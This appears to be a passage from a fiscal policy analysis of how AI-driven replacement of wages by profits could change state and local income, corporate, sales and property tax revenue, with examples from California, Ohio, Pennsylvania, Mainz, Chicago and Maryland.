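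Stock pay explains a good part of the contrast. Its share of California's income tax withholding rose from a little over 6 percent to 10 percent over roughly three years, ending in 2025, according to CalMatters (2026). By December 2026, stock pay at ten large technology companies made up about 13 percent of withholding, or $14 billion a year, and had supplied nearly 40 percent of the year's growth in withholding, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *California Economy and Taxes* (2026).

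Those amounts are large compared with the tax lost through job cuts. Even if all 24,200 lost information jobs had paid $250,000 and nobody had found other work, California would have lost less than $500 million in income tax. Withholding on stock pay rose by about $4 billion over roughly the same period. This comparison leaves out people whom employers never hired, but there would have to be a very large number of them for the lost tax to match that increase.

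Withholding on everything except big technology companies' stock pay was also growing by about 8 percent a year in late 2025, while employment was flat and total pay was up only about 2 percent. The Legislative Analyst's Office could not fully explain this growth but suspected an indirect link to the stock market. It pointed to the end of 2022, when withholding fell by nearly $3 billion from a year earlier after share prices had dropped. Jobs and wages had barely changed, and stock units accounted for little of the decline.

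Tax payments that mostly reflect investment and business income rose even faster. In December 2025 and January 2026, they were more than 50 percent higher than a year earlier, the Legislative Analyst's Office found. By contrast, in autumn 2025 sales of taxable goods were flat, and sales and corporation taxes were growing more slowly than usual, according to the office's *The 2026-27 Budget* (2025).

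Asset income can therefore outweigh weak hiring for at least three years in a state where both the companies and many of their owners are based. However, California has not experienced decoupling, because total pay was still growing, and nobody has established how much of the weak hiring AI caused. Most states would not do as well as California. The top 1 percent of earners paid half of California's personal income tax in 2021, and the Bay Area supplies more than 40 percent of it, according to KQED's *Why California's Tech Industry Tax Contributions Are a Double-Edged Sword*. Ohio and Pennsylvania, for example, have no comparable concentration of technology wealth.

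### The deficits behind the boom

California still expects deficits. Yu (2026) reported in *Becerra faces $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms* that the Legislative Analyst's November forecast has a gap of just $2 billion at the end of fiscal 2027-28, but that the gap could reach $15 billion a year by 2028-29. Spending commitments exceed what the state can expect to collect once growth slows. The state constitution also directs much of any windfall to schools, reserves and debt. In the November 2025 forecast, $11 billion of extra revenue triggered more than $10 billion of these obligations.

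If the stock market peaked at the end of 2026 and crashed during 2027, annual deficits would exceed $30 billion. Yu puts the deficit at $35 billion by 2028-29, so the crash would add roughly $20 billion a year to existing deficits. The Legislative Analyst's Office expects that reserves and borrowing would not be enough, and the state would almost certainly need large, lasting spending cuts or tax increases within a couple of years.

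A loss of that size is plausible given the state's history. After earlier booms, the state's revenue fell 18 percent in 2001-02, 17 percent in 2008-09 and 21 percent in 2022-23. Small downturns have usually done little lasting damage, but major ones have cut income tax revenue by 30 percent for three years, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *California Economy & Taxes Blog* (2026). The office warned in May that a repeat of the dot-com bust could cut revenue by $100 billion, presumably over several years.

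The timing is much harder to predict. The office also thought the market was overheated in November 2025, when it projected structural deficits of about $35 billion a year from 2027-28. Share prices kept rising, and the projected deficits shrank, partly because the legislature also made lasting budget cuts. The office's main forecast still deliberately assumes weaker revenue than recent collections suggest. It puts revenue $11 billion above the June budget over three fiscal years, while Sisney (2026), in *Taxes $7.7 billion ahead of forecast since April*, calculated that the recent trend would put it about $30 billion above. Sisney stressed that the outcome could fall outside this range. In the week before that calculation, the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell by almost 9 percent and then recovered about half the loss.

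A fall in the stock market may take months to fully affect income tax revenue. California's income tax revenue has followed the Nasdaq with a delay of about ten months since 2020, according to the Pacific Research Institute's *Stock Market Volatility Is a Growing Threat to California’s Upcoming Budget*. Withholding on stock units responds faster because it depends on the share price on the day they vest.

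### An AI bust and decoupling are different risks

The crash scenario describes a case in which AI disappoints investors, although it is sometimes taken as a warning about what AI will do to state budgets. Share prices fall because companies earn less than expected, but most analysts keep their jobs, at least until a wider recession begins. Under decoupling, AI does what investors hoped and replaces much of the analysts' work. Share prices may stay high while wages weaken.

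AI could transform the economy even if AI stocks crash, as the internet did despite the dot-com crash. A crash could also end the tax windfall that had hidden years of weak wages. Cheap AI could be even worse for tax revenue, with share prices and wages both falling. The table compares California's income tax with the wage tax in Columbus, Ohio.

| Scenario | AI share prices | Total wages | California's income tax | Columbus's wage tax |
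|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boom with weak hiring | Rise | Grow slowly | Grows quickly | Grows slowly |
| AI bust | Fall | Hold up unless a recession follows | Falls sharply, then may recover | Holds up unless a recession follows |
| Decoupling with high AI profits | Rise, then level off | Stagnate or fall | May grow at first, then weakens | Stagnates or falls |
| Decoupling with cheap AI | Fall | Stagnate or fall | Falls because both wages and gains weaken | Stagnates or falls |

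A budget office should therefore test the stock market crash and the loss of wages separately before combining them. It should also forecast ordinary wages, stock pay and investment gains separately, because a single growth rate for the whole income tax can hide weak growth in ordinary wages. In November 2026, for example, California's withholding was 42 percent higher than a year earlier, but about $1 billion of the increase was a one-time payment connected with Anthropic's stock market listing, and another $1.6 billion came from a shift in the timing of a holiday. Without those, withholding grew by about 8 percent. If stock pay supplied its usual 40 percent of that growth, withholding on all other pay grew by only about 5 percent, and some of that probably depended on the stock market too.

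### Cities that tax only wages

Local wage taxes give cities much less protection. Ohio law bars cities from taxing most interest, dividends and capital gains, so a Columbus resident who makes a large gain on AI stocks owes the city no tax on it. If the $250,000 analyst works in Columbus and finds no new job, the city loses $6,250 a year. If the analyst takes a $120,000 job in the city, the loss is $3,250.

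Philadelphia is even more exposed, because its wage tax takes about 3.7 percent of residents' pay and is the city's largest tax. The city collects about $9,250 a year on the analyst's pay, more than the $7,675 that Pennsylvania collects. A separate school district tax covers residents' dividends and some short-term gains, but not gains on shares held for more than six months. Many other Pennsylvania municipalities levy smaller taxes on earned income. New York City is an exception among large cities, because its income tax covers residents' investment income as well as their wages.

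Because these cities tax wages at flat rates, they would avoid the extra loss that California's graduated rates would cause. A city that loses 3.6 percent of its payroll loses 3.6 percent of its wage tax, no matter how well paid the workers were. Stock pay could help a little, because cities generally treat it as wages, but the technology companies with the largest stock gains employ most of their staff elsewhere.

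Local forecasters should therefore start with the payrolls of their own city's industries rather than borrow the growth rate of a state income tax that includes investment gains. They also need to look for slow losses. If payrolls in Columbus grew by 1 percent a year for five years instead of 4 percent, wage tax revenue would still rise every year but would end up about 14 percent lower than with the faster growth.

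## Taxing the profits: which state gets them

When wages turn into profit, a state that loses personal income tax can recover some of the money through its corporate income tax. Nationally, the gain might come close to the loss. If 5 percent of wages became corporate profit, profits would rise by about 16 percent, and the fall in personal income tax and the rise in corporate income tax would each equal a little under 2 percent of all state taxes. This rough estimate assumes that the lost wages were taxed at an average rate and that states could tax the new profit as fully as they tax existing profit.

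Most states would do better or worse than the average, because a state loses wage tax when people who work there earn less, but gains corporate tax mainly when companies make profitable sales there.

### How a state taxes a national company

A state starts with the profit on a company's federal tax return. It adds or subtracts the items that its own law treats differently, takes the share that its apportionment formula assigns to the state, and applies its tax rate. The table shows the calculation for a hypothetical company.

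| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Profit on the federal return | $1,000 million |
| Add equipment write-offs that the state doesn't yet allow | +$200 million |
| Subtract income of foreign subsidiaries | −$100 million |
| National profit under the state's rules | $1,100 million |
| Share of the company's sales in the state | 5% |
| Profit taxable in the state | $55 million |
| State tax at 7% | $3.85 million |

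States start from the federal return when they calculate taxable profit, so Congress can shrink their tax bases by changing the federal definition of profit. Weaker federal enforcement can have the same effect, because state auditors typically follow up audits that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) opens (Davis 2025, *Sharp Turn in Federal Policy Brings Significant Risks for State Tax Revenues*). By April 2025, about 11,400 IRS employees had lost their jobs or taken buyouts that year.

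### Why the jobs and the profit part ways

The traditional apportionment formula gives equal weight to the in-state shares of a company's property, payroll and sales. Many states have switched to counting only sales, to favor companies that produce in the state and to collect more of the tax from outsiders, according to the Tax Foundation, a tax-policy think tank. It listed 29 jurisdictions that counted only sales in tax year 2020. *State and Local Tax* (2026), from the law firm Kilpatrick, reports that the trend has continued.

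Suppose a company has 40 percent of its payroll, 40 percent of its property and 10 percent of its sales in one state. Its national payroll is $250 million, so $100 million of that is in the state, and its profit is $100 million. AI then allows it to halve its payroll there, and the $50 million it saves becomes profit.

| | Property, payroll and sales count equally | Only sales count |
|---|---|---|
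| State's share of profit before the cuts | 30% | 10% |
| Taxable profit before | $30 million | $10 million |
| State's share of profit after the cuts | 25% | 10% |
| Taxable profit after | $37.5 million | $15 million |
| Extra tax on profits at 7% | $525,000 | $350,000 |
| Tax lost on wages at 6% | $3 million | $3 million |

The state recovers less than a fifth of its loss under either formula. The traditional formula gives it more of the profit to tax, but the state's share shrinks as the jobs disappear. Another state with 10 percent of the company's sales and none of its staff would lose nothing and would gain $350,000 under a sales-only formula.

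Sales-based formulas give states a claim on the profits of AI companies based elsewhere. For physical goods, the sale generally counts in the state where the buyer receives them. For services and intangible products such as software, Kilpatrick describes competing rules. Older rules assign the sale to the state where the seller does the work, while newer ones assign it to the customer's market. If a law firm in Philadelphia pays a San Francisco company for AI that replaces its junior lawyers, a market-based rule counts that sale in Pennsylvania, even if the AI company employs nobody there.

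California counts only sales, so it gets no extra corporate tax merely because an AI company has its headquarters there. It benefits from being home to AI companies mainly by taxing their employees' stock pay and their shareholders' gains. States have already faced similar questions about where to tax a sale. Agrawal and Fox (2026) argue in *The Smarter State* that many of the tax problems AI creates resemble those from e-commerce, digitalization and remote work.

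Companies can also challenge the formula. In March 2026, a California trial court let the Virginia-based meat producer Smithfield use the traditional three-part formula instead of California's sales-only one, according to the accounting firm RSM's *State corporate income tax law changes first quarter 2026* (2026). The court found that counting only sales overstated Smithfield's activity in California (Arvold and Myers, *Quarterly State Income Tax Roundup*, 2026). The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but if higher courts adopted its reasoning, states with many customers and few workers could lose some of the profit they now tax.

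### Where profit escapes

Six states have no ordinary corporate income tax: Nevada, Ohio, South Dakota, Texas, Washington and Wyoming. When a company sells to customers in Texas, a sales-only formula assigns part of its profit to Texas, and other states usually can't tax that part. Texas does levy a franchise tax, and a company may be able to deduct its payroll from the revenue it is taxed on. A consulting firm that replaces staff with AI could therefore owe more, but the rate is below 1 percent.

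Immediate write-offs can delay the tax on profits for years. The federal One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 lets companies deduct the full cost of most equipment and domestic research in the year they pay for it. Suppose a company buys $100 million of servers and one state taxes all of its profit at 7 percent. If the company had to spread the deduction evenly over five years, it would deduct $20 million a year. With an immediate write-off, it deducts the whole $100 million in the first year, so the state collects $5.6 million less that year and $1.4 million more in each of the next four.

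The state eventually recovers the revenue it lost to deductions on those servers. But if the company buys more servers every year, its new deductions keep exceeding the ones that have run out. So a state could lose wage tax during an AI investment boom and wait years for much of the corporate tax. AI companies that lost money in their early years can also deduct some of those losses from later profits.

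States don't have to copy these federal rules. Arvold and Myers found that some had adopted them and others had rejected particular provisions, including the write-offs for equipment and research. An earlier *Quarterly State Income Tax Roundup* (Arvold and Santoro, 2026) lists California, Delaware, Illinois, Michigan, Pennsylvania and Texas among the states that had passed laws or issued guidance on the matter by the end of 2025. RSM reported that Washington, D.C., told companies to keep using its own rules while it disputed federal action against those rules.

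Companies can also book profits abroad. A company might transfer the rights to its software to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and then pay that subsidiary to use them, which lowers its American profit. Federal law counts some of the subsidiary's earnings as the parent company's income, but many states exclude much of it. Tax Analysts' *MTC Briefing Book Highlights Foreign Income Conformity Traps* (2026) reports that the Multistate Tax Commission, an organization of state tax agencies, warned that these gaps could cost states significant revenue.

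Some states exclude this income deliberately. In May 2026, Iowa passed a law intended to let companies deduct the net income of their foreign subsidiaries, according to the accounting firm PwC's *Second quarter 2026 state and local tax developments* (2026). Others are still deciding how to treat it. A speaker at a tax administrators' conference, quoted by TaxProf Blog, said many states were using special apportionment methods to work out what to do with foreign income.

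Companies can also shift profit between subsidiaries within the United States. If a state taxes each subsidiary separately, a company can have its subsidiary there pay royalties to another subsidiary in a state that doesn't tax them. Many states prevent this by making the whole group file one combined return, although that return often leaves out foreign subsidiaries.

Finally, many law, accounting and consulting firms are partnerships, whose owners pay personal income tax on the profits. If a law firm replaces junior lawyers with software, its partners' incomes rise, and a state with a graduated income tax might collect more on that added income than it did on the junior lawyers' wages. A forecast that also included this profit in the corporate tax base would count it twice.

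Most American cities do not tax profits, so they could benefit from higher profits only indirectly, through state aid, spending or property values. They would not automatically receive a share of the state's corporate tax.

### Two states with the same tax rates

Suppose $200 billion of wages nationwide becomes profit. State A accounts for 6 percent of the lost wages and 3 percent of the sales. State B accounts for 3 percent of each. Both states tax wages at 6 percent and profits at 7 percent, and use a sales-only formula.

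| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Lost wages | $12 billion | $6 billion |
| Tax lost on wages | −$720 million | −$360 million |
| Profit assigned to the state | $6 billion | $6 billion |
| Tax gained if all that profit is taxable | +$420 million | +$420 million |
| Net result | −$300 million | +$60 million |
| Tax gained if half the profit escapes | +$210 million | +$210 million |
| Net result if half escapes | −$510 million | −$150 million |

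Although both states tax profits at a higher rate than wages, State A loses revenue even if it can tax all the profit assigned to it, because its share of the lost wages is twice its share of sales. It might be a state with a large finance or software industry that serves customers across the country. State B gains revenue only if it can tax at least 86 percent of the profit assigned to it.

A state breaks even when:

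tax rate on profits × share of profit it can tax × its share of sales = tax rate on wages × its share of lost wages

State A would need a 12 percent tax on profits to break even if no profit escaped the tax, and 24 percent if half did. The 24 percent rate is more than triple its current 7 percent, whereas Price and Suresh calculated that federal corporate rates would have to roughly double. If half the profit escaped, adding one percentage point to the rate would raise only $30 million. Taxing the escaped half at the current rate would raise $210 million, as much as doubling the rate to 14 percent. State A would gain even more, $360 million, if it had 3 percent of the lost wages instead of 6 percent.

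The assumption that half the profit escapes is illustrative, but a rough check suggests it isn't extreme. Davis's figures imply that states collect about $1.4 trillion in taxes a year. Corporate income tax, at 11 percent of that, would bring in about $155 billion, or just under 4 percent of the $4.1 trillion in corporate profits. If every state had a 7 percent rate, states would be taxing a little more than half of all profits. Actual rates vary, and some of the profit that appears to escape belongs to companies whose owners pay personal income tax on it. A forecaster could run the same check for a single state by dividing its corporate tax revenue by its estimated share of national profits and comparing the result with its tax rate.

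The example also assumes that all the lost wages become profit. If companies cut their prices instead, both states would gain less corporate tax. The example leaves out taxes on dividends and capital gains, which could raise State A's revenue if many of the companies' owners lived there.

### Mainz and the vaccine windfall

German cities do tax profits. Their trade tax, the *Gewerbesteuer*, brings in about half of municipal tax revenue on average, according to the state-owned development bank KfW's *Kommunale Finanzen*. The tax is calculated as follows:

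trade tax = taxable business profit × 3.5 percent × the city's multiplier

The national government sets the 3.5 percent rate, and each city chooses its own multiplier. A multiplier of 440 percent, which Mainz had in 2021, makes the tax 15.4 percent of profit. The average multiplier in towns with at least 20,000 people was 438 percent in 2025, according to *10-Jahres-Entwicklung der Hebesätze in den Gemeinden ab 20.000 Einwohnern* (2025), a survey by the German chambers of commerce (DIHK).

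Mainz, a city of about 224,000 people, is home to BioNTech, which developed a Covid-19 vaccine with Pfizer. The company's profits rose sharply in 2021, and the city's total tax revenue nearly quadrupled. The table's figures for 2020 to 2024 come from the city's statistical yearbook, Landeshauptstadt Mainz's *Statistischer Jahresbericht 2024* (2026). The 2025 tax figure is a forecast from Landeshauptstadt Mainz's *Finanzcontrollingbericht zum 30.09.2025* (2025), and the other 2025 figures come from City of Mainz's *Mainz City to Post Lower Deficit in 2025* (2026).

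| Mainz, € million | All tax revenue | Surplus or deficit | Loans and bonds at year-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 375 | +40 | 1,171 |
| 2021 | 1,413 | +651 | 918 |
| 2022 | 1,374 | +479 | 650 |
| 2023 | 473 | −103 | 475 |
| 2024 | 624 | −58 | 457 |
| 2025 | 524 (forecast) | −64 | 513 |

Mainz used much of the windfall to pay off debt, a lasting benefit. It also cut its multiplier from 440 to 310 percent for 2022, which reduced the tax on a given profit by 30 percent. When demand for the vaccine fell, tax revenue dropped by two thirds in one year. The multiplier stayed at 310 percent in 2023, so lower profits must explain most of that drop.

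The city then overestimated the recovery. Its 2024 budget assumed €831 million in tax revenue and a surplus of €133 million, but tax revenue came in €207 million lower and the city ran a deficit, according to its annual accounts (Landeshauptstadt Mainz, *Jahresabschluss 2024*). Mainz froze spending in August 2024, after the state's supervisory authority rejected a revised budget. It also received no general equalization grants in 2023 or 2024, probably because the grant formula still counted tax revenue from the boom.

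Mainz kept its multiplier at 310 percent through 2024. According to DIHK's figures, the average for larger towns in its state then jumped from 398 to 424 percent in 2025, probably because Mainz raised its multiplier. The city's 2025 deficit would have been about €109 million without a one-time gain from a reserve. In April 2026, the supervisory authority approved the city's budget with conditions but concluded that its finances would not be sustainable in the foreseeable future (City of Mainz, *ADD approves Mainz city budget subject to conditions*, 2026). The authority told Mainz to find more revenue, and in July the city introduced a lodging tax, which it expects to raise about €4 million a year.

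The loss of the windfall doesn't explain the whole deficit. Tax revenue in 2024 was still 67 percent higher than in 2020, but total operating revenue had risen by only 25 percent, partly because Mainz no longer received the grants. Operating spending had risen by 44 percent over the same period, with social spending alone growing by €111 million. Many German cities face similar pressures, so Mainz might have had a deficit even if BioNTech had never made its vaccine.

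BioNTech cut back further in September 2026, announcing that it would close three German plants after failing to sell them (taz, *Verkauf der Standorte gescheitert*, 2026). The closures affected about 1,800 jobs (ntv, *Biontech schließt Tübinger Werk*, 2026). AI profits might last much longer than profits from a pandemic vaccine, but a city that relied on one AI company would face a similar risk if a competitor overtook that company.

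### What happens when a city raises the rate

Mannheim, another German city with a budget deficit, is considering raising its multiplier from 430 to 470 percent in 2027. The increase would bring in about €31 million a year if companies did nothing to avoid it, according to the economic research institute ZEW's *Höhere Gewerbesteuer könnte weniger einbringen als erwartet* (2026). A moderate response, such as companies shifting profits to nearby towns, would reduce that to about €21 million. The city's overall gain would be about €26 million, because it would also pay less to other governments and later receive more equalization aid.

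A credible promise to end the tax increase after two years would discourage companies from moving, but some would delay taking profits until the rate fell. In ZEW's example, the temporary increase raises slightly less than half the extra revenue of a permanent one. These calculations are illustrative, based on how companies in other German towns responded, and are not a prediction of how companies in Mannheim would behave.

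Germany also divides a company's trade tax base among its locations mainly by payroll. If BioNTech replaced staff in Mainz but not elsewhere, Mainz's share of the company's taxable profit would fall. The problem is milder for Ohio's cities because they generally count property, payroll and sales equally. If the company that cut $50 million from its payroll had been in Columbus, with the same shares of its property, payroll and sales in the city, Columbus would have lost $1.25 million in wage tax and gained less than $190,000 in tax on profits.

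## Forecasting sales taxes when paychecks shrink

A state that taxes neither wages nor profits can still lose revenue when pay falls, because workers buy less. The loss arrives later than the loss of income tax and is usually smaller. A forecaster can estimate it as:

change in sales tax = tax rate × (taxable purchases added by owners and businesses − taxable purchases lost by workers)

### How spending falls after a job loss

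Ganong and Noel (2019), in *Consumer Spending During Unemployment*, used the bank records of 182,000 households that received unemployment benefits between 2014 and 2016. These households' spending on nondurables, such as food and fuel, fell by 6 percent when the job ended and by less than 1 percent a month while benefits lasted. It fell by another 12 percent when benefits ran out, usually after six months, which left it about a fifth below its level before the job loss. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Unemployment and models of U.S. consumption* attributes only about a quarter of the initial 6 percent drop to work-related costs.

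Many households did not save for the end of their benefits, even though they could see it coming. In New Jersey, where many people received their last paycheck and first benefit payment in the same week, they seem to have spent much of the extra money immediately. In Florida, where benefits were smaller relative to income and lasted only four months, spending fell further at first and dropped sharply again two months earlier than elsewhere. A sales tax forecast therefore needs to account for the size and length of the state's benefits and any federal additions to them. Ganong, Greig and colleagues (2021) found in *Spending and Job Search Impacts of Expanded Unemployment Benefits* that spending responded more to the extra benefits of the pandemic than standard models predicted.

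The households in the 2019 study were typical recipients of unemployment benefits, and highly paid analysts might behave differently. Analysts usually have more savings, which slows the fall in spending, but benefits are capped and replace a smaller share of a large salary. Analysts might also cut spending sooner if they thought their occupation was disappearing. In the study, 19 percent of people still looking for work found it in the month before benefits ran out, so many had good reason to expect another paycheck. Graduates whom employers never hire generally get no benefits because they have no work history.

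Durable goods such as cars, furniture and computers are the easiest purchases to postpone. American sales of new cars and light trucks fell by more than a third between 2007 and 2009, though tight credit was partly responsible. Ganong and Noel found that households also cut back on groceries and medical copayments, but most states don't tax those, whereas they lose the full sales tax on a postponed sofa.

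### One household that loses a $150,000 salary

Suppose a household's only income is a $150,000 salary, and state and local sales taxes add up to 8 percent. The table shows the household during a year without work and then in a job at 70 percent of the old pay. The spending cuts are assumptions, loosely based on Ganong and Noel's results but with larger cuts in durable goods.

| Per month | Old job | Months 1–6, with benefits | Months 7–12, no benefits | New job at $105,000 |
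|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take-home income | $9,500 | $2,600 | $0 | $6,900 |
| Durable goods (taxed) | $1,000 | $600 | $400 | $700 |
| Other taxed purchases | $2,000 | $1,800 | $1,500 | $1,600 |
| Untaxed purchases | $5,000 | $4,700 | $4,000 | $3,900 |
| Total spending | $8,000 | $7,100 | $5,900 | $6,200 |
| Sales tax | $240 | $192 | $152 | $184 |

During the year without work, the household's income falls by 86 percent, its spending by 19 percent and the sales tax it pays by 28 percent, or $816. If a single person lost the same salary, California would lose $10,389 a year in income tax.

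The household needs more than $60,000 of savings to spend this much, and one with less would have to cut back sooner. The new job doesn't restore the old level of spending, so the state and its localities keep losing $672 a year.

### What the owners buy

If the lost salary becomes profit, shareholders can spend some of the gain. Economists commonly estimate that people spend 3 to 5 cents a year out of each extra dollar of share wealth. In the example, the household with the new job spends 48 cents less for each dollar of salary it lost.

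The gap is smaller than it looks, because the figure for shareholders is a share of wealth and the figure for workers is a share of annual income. If shares are worth $20 for each dollar of annual profit, as assumed earlier, a lasting extra dollar of annual profit makes shareholders $20 richer. At 3 cents per dollar of wealth, they would spend up to 60 cents more a year. Shareholders as a whole might therefore replace the workers' lost spending, provided share prices stayed high.

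The state where the workers live would still probably lose sales tax revenue. If its residents owned a tenth of the shares, those shareholders would spend 6 cents more for each dollar of lost salary, an eighth of what the workers had cut from their spending. Wealthy shareholders may also spend more of their money on travel and on services that the state doesn't tax.

Maryland's sales tax revenue grew despite a weak job market, rising by 7.1 percent in fiscal 2026 to $6.48 billion (Comptroller of Maryland, 2026). State analysts described a continuing "job recession" in September 2026, according to WCBM's *Maryland revenue outlook improves, but officials say budget shortfall still looms* (2026). Analysts attributed the strength of income and sales taxes partly to capital gains, taxable consumer spending and changes in tax law, including a new tax on technology services. If that tax raised the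 $110 million the state expected, sales tax revenue from everything else still grew by about 5 percent. Federal job cuts probably explain much of Maryland's weak employment, so this is evidence about sales taxes in general more than about AI.

Florida's sales tax figures were less encouraging. The Florida Office of Economic & Demographic Research's *Monthly Revenue Report* (2026) shows that general revenue finished fiscal 2026 1.7 percent above forecast, with more than two thirds of the gain coming from corporate income tax, while June's sales tax fell $22.5 million short. Decoupling could produce strong corporate tax and weak sales tax together, but so could many other things, and one month's shortfall is weak evidence.

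### What the tax covers

Most states tax most goods but only some services, and generally leave out rent, tuition and legal advice, so their sales tax revenue grows more slowly than consumer spending when services grow faster than goods. Texas taxes more services than many states. Its sales tax payments from the services sector were nearly 9 percent higher in June 2026 than a year earlier, while those from retailers were up just over 3 percent, according to *State Sales Tax Revenue Totaled $4.2 Billion in June* (2026). Leaving services untaxed would matter more if AI moves tax bases toward consumption, as Agrawal and Fox expect.

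AI could widen the gaps in the sales tax base. If a family replaces a tax-preparation program that is subject to sales tax with an AI subscription that isn't, the state loses the tax even if the family spends the same amount.

But AI can also create taxable sales where there were none. Suppose a Pennsylvania company replaces a $60,000 bookkeeper with a $6,000 AI subscription. The state loses $1,842 in income tax if the bookkeeper finds no other job. It gains $360 in sales tax, because it charges 6 percent on software used over the internet and charged no sales tax on the bookkeeper's salary.

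Most of the rules that apply to AI subscriptions were written for older software, and they vary widely. Colorado has taxed software bought in a store but exempted the same software when customers download it. In April 2026, a state Senate panel advanced a bill to end that exemption, according to *State & Local Tax Meets AI* (Menter and Sutton, 2026). The next table shows the tax on a $1,000 business subscription, assuming tax authorities treat AI like other software used over the internet. It leaves out local taxes except Chicago's.

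| Place | Treatment | Tax on $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago | Lease of a computer, taxed at 15% | $150 |
| Pennsylvania | Software, taxed at 6% | $60 |
| Texas | Data processing, taxed at 6.25% on four fifths of the price | $50 |
| New York State | Software, taxed at 4% | $40 |
| Maryland | Technology service, taxed at 3% | $30 |
| Illinois outside Chicago | Generally untaxed | $0 |

### Chicago's tax on leased computing

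Chicago taxes the rental of almost anything except real estate, including tools, cars and tuxedos. The city counts running software on another company's computers as renting those computers. The legal term is a "non-possessory computer lease," according to the accounting firm CohnReznick. The tax therefore covers Microsoft 365, Amazon Web Services and ChatGPT, as the advocacy group Illinois Policy points out in *Using Microsoft, Salesforce, ChatGPT will cost more under Johnson’s Cloud Tax*.

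The rate rose from 9 percent to 11 percent in 2025 and 15 percent in 2026. Mayor Brandon Johnson had proposed 14 percent for 2026, which the city expected to raise $1.1 billion, including $333 million from the increase. The city council chose 15 percent in its own budget and passed the revenue measure 29 to 19, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Chicago City Council Passes Revenue Measure Without Head Tax* (2025). At 14 percent, the tax would have covered about 7 percent of the city's roughly $16 billion budget. The $1.1 billion includes tax on the cars and tuxedos, so it isn't an estimate of revenue from AI.

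Gorcyca reports in *Mayor Wants to Raise Chicago's Rental Tax to 20%* that Johnson now wants a 20 percent rate for most leases, which the mayor's office estimates would raise another $234 million. At the 2026 estimate of about $79 million per percentage point, five more points would raise about $390 million. The mayor's figure is lower partly because vehicle leases would stay at 15 percent and the rate on film equipment would fall to 11 percent. The city may also expect customers to lease less.

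A majority of aldermen said in November that they wouldn't support the increase. Later that month, CBS News' *Mayor Johnson revises 2027 Chicago budget plan* reported that even Johnson's revised budget was unlikely to win a majority.

Johnson presents the increase as a tax on big technology companies. The mayor's office says large corporations generate 77 percent of the revenue and names Google and Amazon among the biggest payers. But Gorcyca, of the Illinois Policy Institute, notes that the law requires the customer to pay the tax and the provider only to collect it. Providers might absorb some of the tax by lowering their prices, but Chicago businesses probably bear much of it.

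Other cities are basing taxes on where customers are. In 2024, San Francisco voters approved a business tax that puts less weight on payroll and more on customers' location, according to Cozen O'Connor Public Strategies' *Major Cities Are Rethinking Who Pays as Fiscal Pressures Rise* (2026). A company that replaced its San Francisco staff with AI would reduce its tax there by less than it would have under the old formula.

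### Maryland's tax on technology services

Maryland's tax on data, information technology and software publishing services has raised far less than expected. The state began taxing these services at 3 percent in fiscal 2026 and continued to tax digital products at 6 percent. Officials wanted to adapt the tax system to a market moving from products to services, and to help close a $3.3 billion structural deficit, according to Government Technology's *What to Know About Maryland’s Tax on IT and Data Services*.

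| Maryland's 3% technology tax | Original estimate | Estimate in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 | $500 million | $110 million |
| Fiscal 2027 | $609 million | $220 million |

Maryland cut its revenue estimates for its 3 percent sales tax on IT services after collecting only about $35 million in two quarters, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Maryland Slashes IT Services Sales Tax Revenue Expectations* (2026). The original estimate for fiscal 2026 implied $16.7 billion of taxable sales, and the new one implied $3.7 billion. For later years, the state expects about half the revenue it first projected. Conduit Street's *State Revenue Forecast Improves for Now, Softens Ahead* (2026) reported that ordinary sales tax collections were growing by 4.8 percent at the time, so weak consumer spending doesn't explain the shortfall.

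Ben Yelin of the University of Maryland told the news site Technical.ly that some companies may not have known about the new tax. If so, revenue should improve as they learn to comply. The state may also have overestimated how much of this business it could tax. A company that uses a service in several states can file a certificate that lets it pay each state tax only on the use there. From January 2027, Maryland will require companies to get authorization before using these certificates, according to the Sales Tax Institute's *Maryland's New Tech Tax Targets Digital Services* (2026).

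New digital taxes can also fail in court. Maryland passed a separate tax on digital advertising in 2021 to help pay for schools. A court struck it down in August 2026 and ordered refunds (CBS News, *Court strikes down Maryland's first-in-the-nation digital ad tax*). The state is appealing (Bramwell 2026, *Maryland Fight for Digital Ad Tax is Not Over—Yet*). Forecasters should be cautious about counting revenue from such a tax until the courts have settled whether it is legal.

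### Taxing the same output twice

Economists often object to sales taxes on the tools businesses buy, because the final customer may pay tax again on the cost of those tools. Suppose a furniture maker buys $1,000 of AI design work in a state with a 6 percent sales tax. It pays $60 in tax and adds the full $1,060 to the price of its furniture. Its customers then pay $63.60 in tax on that amount, so the state collects $123.60 in all. If an employee had done the design for $1,000, the state would have collected only $60 in sales tax.

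The tax therefore gives companies a reason to do work themselves rather than buy it from specialists. It can also penalize a company that buys services from its own subsidiary. Maryland exempted many sales within a corporate group in May 2026, according to Sales Tax Institute's *Maryland Carves Out a Sales Tax Exemption for Intercompany Digital Transactions*.

The objection is weaker when the final product is untaxed. If a Chicago law firm uses AI to draft contracts, its clients pay no sales tax on its fees, so the city's lease tax is the only tax on that part of the service. The firm does pay a tax that a competitor in the suburbs avoids. But the tax is unlikely to protect many jobs. Chicago's tax on the $6,000 subscription that replaced a $60,000 bookkeeper would be $900, and the employer would still save more than $53,000.

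Exempting business purchases would avoid double taxation but could remove most of the revenue from a tax like Chicago's. Exemptions can also turn out broader than expected. In 2026, Maryland's highest court ruled that an existing exemption could cover a utility's equipment for transmitting and distributing electricity. WCBM reported that the refund will cost the state $280 million, more than it expects from its technology tax in all of fiscal 2027.

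### When AI gets cheaper

A percentage tax raises less when prices fall, unless customers buy enough extra to make up for it. Chicago's 15 percent tax on the consulting firm's AI in the earlier example would raise about $6 at the monopoly price of nearly $40, but only 60 cents at the competitive price of $4. Customers would have to use ten times as much AI for the city to collect $6 again.

Total spending on AI has so far risen even as the price of a given task has fallen, and it might keep rising. But a forecast based on the number of subscribers or tasks could still be far too high, because sales tax revenue depends on how much customers spend. An excise tax of a fixed amount per unit of computing would avoid this problem.

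## Forecasting property taxes on homes, offices and data centers

Revenue from property tax, the main tax for most local governments, responds slowly to lost wages. A forecaster has to estimate how far property values will fall, how much of that fall will reach tax bills, and when. Each type of property needs its own forecast, because AI could lower the value of homes and offices while filling data centers with expensive equipment.

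### How rents and taxes set the price of a house

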